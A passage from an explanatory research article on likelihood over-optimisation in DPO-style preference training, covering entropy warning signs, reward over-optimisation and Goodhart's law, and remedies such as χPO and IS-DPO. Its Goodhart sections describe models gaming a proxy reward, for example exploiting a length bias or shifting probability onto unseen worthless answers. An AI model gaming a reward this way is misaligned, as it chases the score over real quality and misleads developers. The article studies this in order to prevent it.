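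Some evidence counts against squeezing. In the Cohere runs, cross-input diversity kept rising while entropy fell, but it should have dropped if the models had begun to repeat stock phrases. The proof also covers a single downward push, while DPO makes thousands of updates that push one answer up and another down. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) warn against applying the proof to a whole training run. They measured whether the downward push at earlier checkpoints moved the model towards the fully trained model's answers. On prompts from the training distribution, they saw no clear movement towards those answers. On prompts from a related dataset, the push moved the model away from them early in training and towards them later. Squeezing could therefore still matter for unfamiliar prompts late in training,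 and Cohere's private test prompts may be unfamiliar.

An experiment to distinguish the two explanations would have to record the most probable token at each position and the rank of the preferred token. If Shi and colleagues are right, the preferred token should stop being the most probable at about the time entropy peaks. If squeezing is the cause, the most probable token should stay the same and gain probability as entropy falls. Both could happen at different positions in the same answer, so an average over all tokens would not be enough.

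*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has already made part of this measurement by tracking the log-probabilities of the preferred, dispreferred and most confident answers during DPO in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B. It also tested a training method that computes each update at slightly altered parameter values, and found that the method stopped the most confident answers from gaining probability. If the method also delayed the fall in entropy, that would be good evidence for squeezing.

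Depending on its cause, falling entropy may be a reason to change the fine-tuning that precedes DPO, not only to stop early. Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the dispreferred answers, so that the dispreferred ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one with ordinary fine-tuning, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six epochs, the figures were 67% and 54%.

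### Falling probability in the top ten

The second warning sign is a decline in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. It appeared in the hinge runs of the 7B model on UltraFeedback, where entropy kept rising and so gave no warning, but the answers could still get worse. Shi and colleagues reason that a flatter distribution makes the output more random and raises the chance of picking a token from outside the top ten. They suggest that this can make a model mix languages, as earlier research had found, but they do not report any mixing in the hinge models' answers.

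The team's sampling settings leave little room for this mechanism. The team used a top-p threshold of 0.75, which limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 75%. Tokens outside the top ten can therefore appear only where the top ten have a combined probability below 75%.

The temperature of 0.5 makes such tokens rarer still, because it squares all the probabilities before rescaling them. Suppose the top ten tokens have a probability of 6% each and another 400 tokens have 0.1% each. After squaring, the top ten hold about 99% of the total. If the software applies the temperature first, no other token can appear. If it applies the threshold first, another token has about a 0.4% chance of appearing at that step. A decline in top-10 mass may well accompany worse answers, but stray tokens are unlikely to be the main cause in these experiments.

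There is also little evidence for this sign. The appendix covers three further settings, two of which include hinge runs, and the top-10 mass did not fall in any of them. Shi and colleagues regard this as consistent with their account, because the runs without falling entropy did not get significantly worse either. That is fair, but these settings therefore did not test whether falling mass predicts worse answers.

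### Using the signs during training

Shi and colleagues propose that developers monitor entropy and top-10 mass during training and stop early once entropy falls below a threshold. Alternatively, developers could adjust the weight of the NLL term as the two measures change, use dropout or noise to keep the model from favouring certain tokens too strongly, or add a loss term that maintains some entropy and top-10 mass. They add that such a constraint should not be too tight, since some tasks, such as picking a random number between 0 and 10, need a broad distribution. They do not give a threshold value and did not test any of these methods.

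A fixed threshold would also fit the paper's findings poorly, because the warning sign is a change in the direction of entropy. Suppose entropy starts at 1 bit, peaks at 1.4 when the answers are best, and drops back to 1.2 as they deteriorate. A threshold of 1.2 would stop training at the start, and a threshold of 0.9 would miss the decline. A rule that stops training after entropy has fallen for several measurements in a row would work better, though it might have ended the 7B runs on the private data before they recovered.

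Both measures are easy to monitor because they use next-token probabilities, which the model computes anyway, and require neither a reward model nor human raters. A developer who already has a trustworthy reward model can instead measure win probability on held-out prompts and keep the best checkpoint. Developers without one would benefit most from the warning signs, but would also have the most trouble noticing a false alarm.

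No later study appears to have tested either warning sign in DAA training. A fair test would fix the stopping rule in advance, apply it to new models and datasets, and compare the checkpoints it selects with those from stopping after a set number of steps.

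## Relation to reward over-optimisation and Goodhart's law

Developers who use RLHF also see answers improve and then get worse as training continues. They call this reward over-optimisation and usually explain it by Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The familiar wording came later, from Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a version that suits machine learning, in which optimising a metric improves a system up to a point, after which further optimisation is useless or harmful.

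### The rise and fall of reward in RLHF

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

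Under reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed this formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

*R* is the gain over the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the one in the DPO loss). The gain peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero when *d* is e (about 2.7) times as large. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7.4 and disappears when it reaches about 55. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. A KL penalty made the model stop drifting sooner, much like early stopping, but did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters.

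Two of the mechanisms covered by Goodhart's law matter here. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal even in ordinary cases. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to unusual cases in which the proxy is no longer correlated with the goal. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

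If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is a fixed fraction of the gain in the proxy. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the proxy. When quality and noise have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better in true quality. Under these assumptions, true quality would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. Since the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. Noise could also produce a decline if very large errors were common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error has a heavier power-law tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases. *The Strong, Weak and Benign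 Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that depend on the goal.

### The same curve without a reward model

DAAs have no separate reward model to exploit, but their results can follow the same curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (June 2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using each of DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased.

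Runs with a small β, which lets the model drift further from the reference, typically did best after a quarter of an epoch and then declined as the KL divergence grew. The 1B model drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately. IPO kept the models closer to the reference, and the 6.9B model trained with it declined little or not at all. This agrees with the argument for IPO's fixed target.

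Rafailov and colleagues fitted the formula from the RLHF experiments to their data, with the win rate in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that it follows this particular formula.

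The same paper contains a plot that comes very close to the Cohere result. Its vertical axis is the win rate, and its horizontal axis measures how far the likelihood of preferred answers has fallen:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ref}} - L_\theta}$$

*L* is the average log-likelihood of the preferred answers in a held-out set, written *L*_ref under the reference model and *L*_θ under the trained one. For a fixed reference model and test set, *L*_ref is constant, so the quantity under the root differs from *L*_θ only by a constant and a change of sign, and taking the root only changes the scale. Shi and colleagues plotted *L*_θ itself, averaged per token. In the Pythia experiments, the win rate rose as the likelihood fell, then declined past a threshold. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even needed for improvement. Their paper came out four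 months before the Cohere paper, whose literature review cites their KL results but not this plot.

Length normalisation could change the order of the points. Suppose the test set has one answer of 10 tokens and one of 100. Model A lowers the log-likelihood of the short answer by 5, and model B lowers that of the long answer by 10, so B has the larger total fall. Dividing each fall by the answer's length gives 0.5 per token for A and 0.1 for B, which reverses the order.

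Rafailov and colleagues also interpreted the likelihood axis differently. If developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers, those answers resemble samples from it. The average fall in their log-likelihood then approximates the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one, which grows as the trained model moves away in any direction. On this interpretation, likelihood is largely another measure of drift, which strengthens the objection that the Cohere plots cannot separate the effect of likelihood from the effect of how far training has gone.

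The Cohere paper still adds a good deal. Shi and colleagues tested larger models on many kinds of task, whereas the main Pythia experiments covered only summaries. They also studied factual recall and output diversity and, most importantly, varied the NLL term. The Pythia plot could not show a model that makes preferred answers more likely on average than the reference does, because plotting it would require the square root of a negative number.

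### Many models minimise the same loss

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the many different models that minimise a DAA's loss. Each training pair constrains only the difference between two answers, and the data cover a tiny fraction of the answers a model could give. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, and the reference model makes *y*₁ and *y*₂ equally likely. One rater prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ and another prefers *y*₂ to *y*₁. The DPO loss on these two judgements is lowest when *y*₁ and *y*₂ remain equally likely. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) satisfy this condition, and so do (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), which put almost everything on an answer that no rater has seen. A model can approach (0, 0, 1) but not reach it, because the loss contains the logarithms of the first two probabilities.

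This example shows which solutions the loss permits, but not which one training reaches. If the reference model starts at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), it is already at a minimum, and the two judgements together do not push it towards *y*₃. The researchers therefore trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem in which it chose one of three actions at each step. The data contained a single preference between two sequences of actions, and the network had first learned to imitate the preferred one. DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted substantial probability from these two sequences to sequences outside the data. Razin and colleagues found the same shift in language models.

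Like DAAs, RLHF learns its reward from a limited set of preference pairs. During reinforcement learning, however, the model generates its own answers, so the KL penalty applies to any answer it has begun to produce. An offline DAA (one that trains only on a fixed dataset) never samples such answers, so an unseen answer can become more probable without being directly penalised. The answer's implicit reward rises with its probability, so the developer cannot use that reward to detect the problem.

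### Which quantity is the proxy

Goodhart's law applies to a measure used as a target. In the Cohere experiments, the most natural candidate is the margin, because DPO trains the model to widen it on the training pairs. Wider margins accompanied better answers early in training and worse ones later, as the law predicts. The Pythia experiments support this reading. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had a discernible relationship with the win rate. This could happen if the win rate rose and then fell as those measures improved, because the two trends would cancel out in a correlation.

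Goodhart's law fits absolute likelihood less well, because plain DPO usually lowers the likelihood of preferred answers. Shi and colleagues define over-optimisation as a proxy measure improving while true performance declines. But late in their DPO runs, likelihood and win probability fell together, so by this definition likelihood was not an over-optimised proxy. Likelihood becomes a target only when a term such as the NLL loss is added, and Goodhart's law then applies to models that make the preferred answers too likely. "Likelihood over-optimisation" therefore covers two faults that need opposite corrections. If the NLL term is too strong, the pressure to keep likelihood high should be reduced, whereas a DPO run that has gone too far should have stopped before likelihood fell so low.

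The reward model that judged the answers is also a proxy, for human opinion, and the experiments did not measure true quality directly. No model was trained against it, so the models had little opportunity to exploit its flaws, although picking the best of many checkpoints by its score would favour some that were merely lucky. Shi and colleagues defend its use by noting that it ranked first on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. That ranking is better evidence of its accuracy on ordinary answers than on the odd ones that a model may write late in training, which matter most for the decline.

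Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the gold model's score as the truth, so any fall in that score was a real fall within their experiment. They acknowledge that this leaves out any mismatch between raters' labels and what people want. Judge error could explain part of the decline in the Cohere experiments, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because Rafailov and colleagues found a similar hump with GPT-4 as the judge.

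### Flawed rewards, overfitting and drift

One reason answers can get worse under DPO is that the implicit reward has picked up a flaw in the data, such as a preference for long answers, and training exploits it. The Pythia models showed this pattern, and the smaller ones relied more on length. But the 2.8B model's performance still peaked and then declined when a length penalty was added to its training, so length was evidently not the only problem. The penalty may even have made the decline worse.

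Overfitting is a different fault, in which the model learns peculiarities of the training pairs that do not carry over to new ones. Gao and colleagues regard it as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. A developer can detect it by comparing the loss on training pairs with the loss on held-out pairs. Overfitting does not explain the early peaks in the Pythia runs very well. After a quarter of an epoch, the model has seen no pair twice, so it has had little chance to memorise them, though it could still have learned some peculiarities of the first pairs.

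Drifting away from the training data can make a model's answers worse even if the model ranks new pairs perfectly. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. A fixed dataset cannot show what would happen if the model gave answers that the dataset does not cover, and held-out pairs from the same source don't cover those answers either. Online training reduces the problem by collecting new feedback on the model's own answers, but this feedback is expensive.

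Huang and colleagues give an example in which this kind of drift also makes the preferred answer less likely. In one version, the reference model gives a decent answer 50% of the time, a poor answer 40% of the time and two rare answers 5% of the time each. The decent answer is worth 0.5, one rare answer is worth 1, and the other two answers are worth 0. If the training data contain neither rare answer, there is no way to tell from them which one is good, and the fitted reward may be higher for the worthless one. In that case, DPO with β = 0.1 raises the probability of the worthless rare answer from 5% to 94% and cuts that of the decent answer from 50% to 6%. The average value of the model's answers falls from 0.30 to 0.03.

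### Two methods for limiting drift

Huang and colleagues' remedy, χPO, presented at ICLR 2025, changes one line of DPO. It replaces log *z* with *z* + log *z*, where *z* = π_θ/π_ref. This corresponds to adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than the KL divergence when an answer becomes far more likely than it was under the reference. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the ideal DPO model can make an answer about 22,000 times as likely as the reference does. The ideal χPO model can make it only about 11 times as likely, up to a constant factor. In the example with the rare answers, χPO has the same error about which answer is good, but the worthless answer gets a probability of only 26% and the decent one rises to 72%.

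Under certain assumptions, χPO provably does nearly as well as any model whose answers the data cover well. DPO with an added supervised term, which keeps the reference model's answers likely, provably lacks this guarantee in general. The χPO result assumes, among other things, that the implicit rewards of any two answers can differ only by a limited amount. This assumption matters because the loss still depends only on training pairs. With the two conflicting judgements about *y*₁ and *y*₂, a model that gives nearly all its probability to *y*₃ would also minimise the χPO loss.

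The method was tested on Reddit summaries using Pythia-1B, with GPT-4o as the judge. The figures are percentages of comparisons won, averaged over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference is within the noise. The benefit appears with longer training or a very small β, which a careful developer would normally avoid. χPO also declined after four epochs at the larger β, so it reduces over-optimisation but does not always prevent it.

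Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, instead change how much each training pair counts. They argue that a DAA's loss approximates a KL penalty only while the model stays close to the reference. Importance sampling, a standard way to estimate averages under one distribution from samples of another, can correct for the distance. Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by

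$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

and caps the weight so that a few pairs cannot dominate. (The paper's formula for the cap prints "max", which would set a minimum instead.) If the reference model wrote the training answers, the uncapped weighted loss estimates the loss on answers that the trained model would write itself. Many preference datasets contain answers from people or other models, so in practice the correction is often inexact.

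The weight differs between the two training runs that had the same DPO loss in the first example. It stays at 1 in the run that moves the answers' log-likelihoods from −50 and −50 to −45 and −55. In the run that moves them to −70 and −80, it drops to about 2 × 10⁻²², so the pair practically stops affecting the model. IS-DPO therefore works much like early stopping applied to each pair, as the researchers also observe.

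They first tested it on Reddit summaries with Llama-3.2-3B, using a gold reward model both to label the data and to judge the results. At β = 0.01, DPO and the versions with a supervised term or a length penalty peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO and χPO avoided this. In a second test, the researchers trained for one epoch at β = 0.05 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH) or on UltraFeedback:

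| Method | HH, reward model (% won) | HH, GPT-4 (% won) | AlpacaEval 2 (% won) | MT-Bench (score out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 | 5.8 | 5.39 |
| DPO with supervised term | 81.5 | 66.5 | 5.8 | 5.29 |
| χPO | 81.3 | 67.2 | 6.9 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 | 74.0 | 6.3 | 5.44 |

IS-DPO beat plain DPO on every measure, but its lead on the last two was narrow, and the paper gives no error estimates for them. χPO beat DPO only on AlpacaEval 2, so stronger protection against drift may hurt performance when DPO has not drifted far. The supervised term did not help on any measure, which agrees with the Cohere results for the NLL term on open-ended prompts.

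Nguyen and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) also tracked the average ratio of the trained model's probability for the training answers to the reference model's. This ratio fell throughout training with IS-DPO, so the method improved on DPO even though the training answers became less likely than they were at the start.
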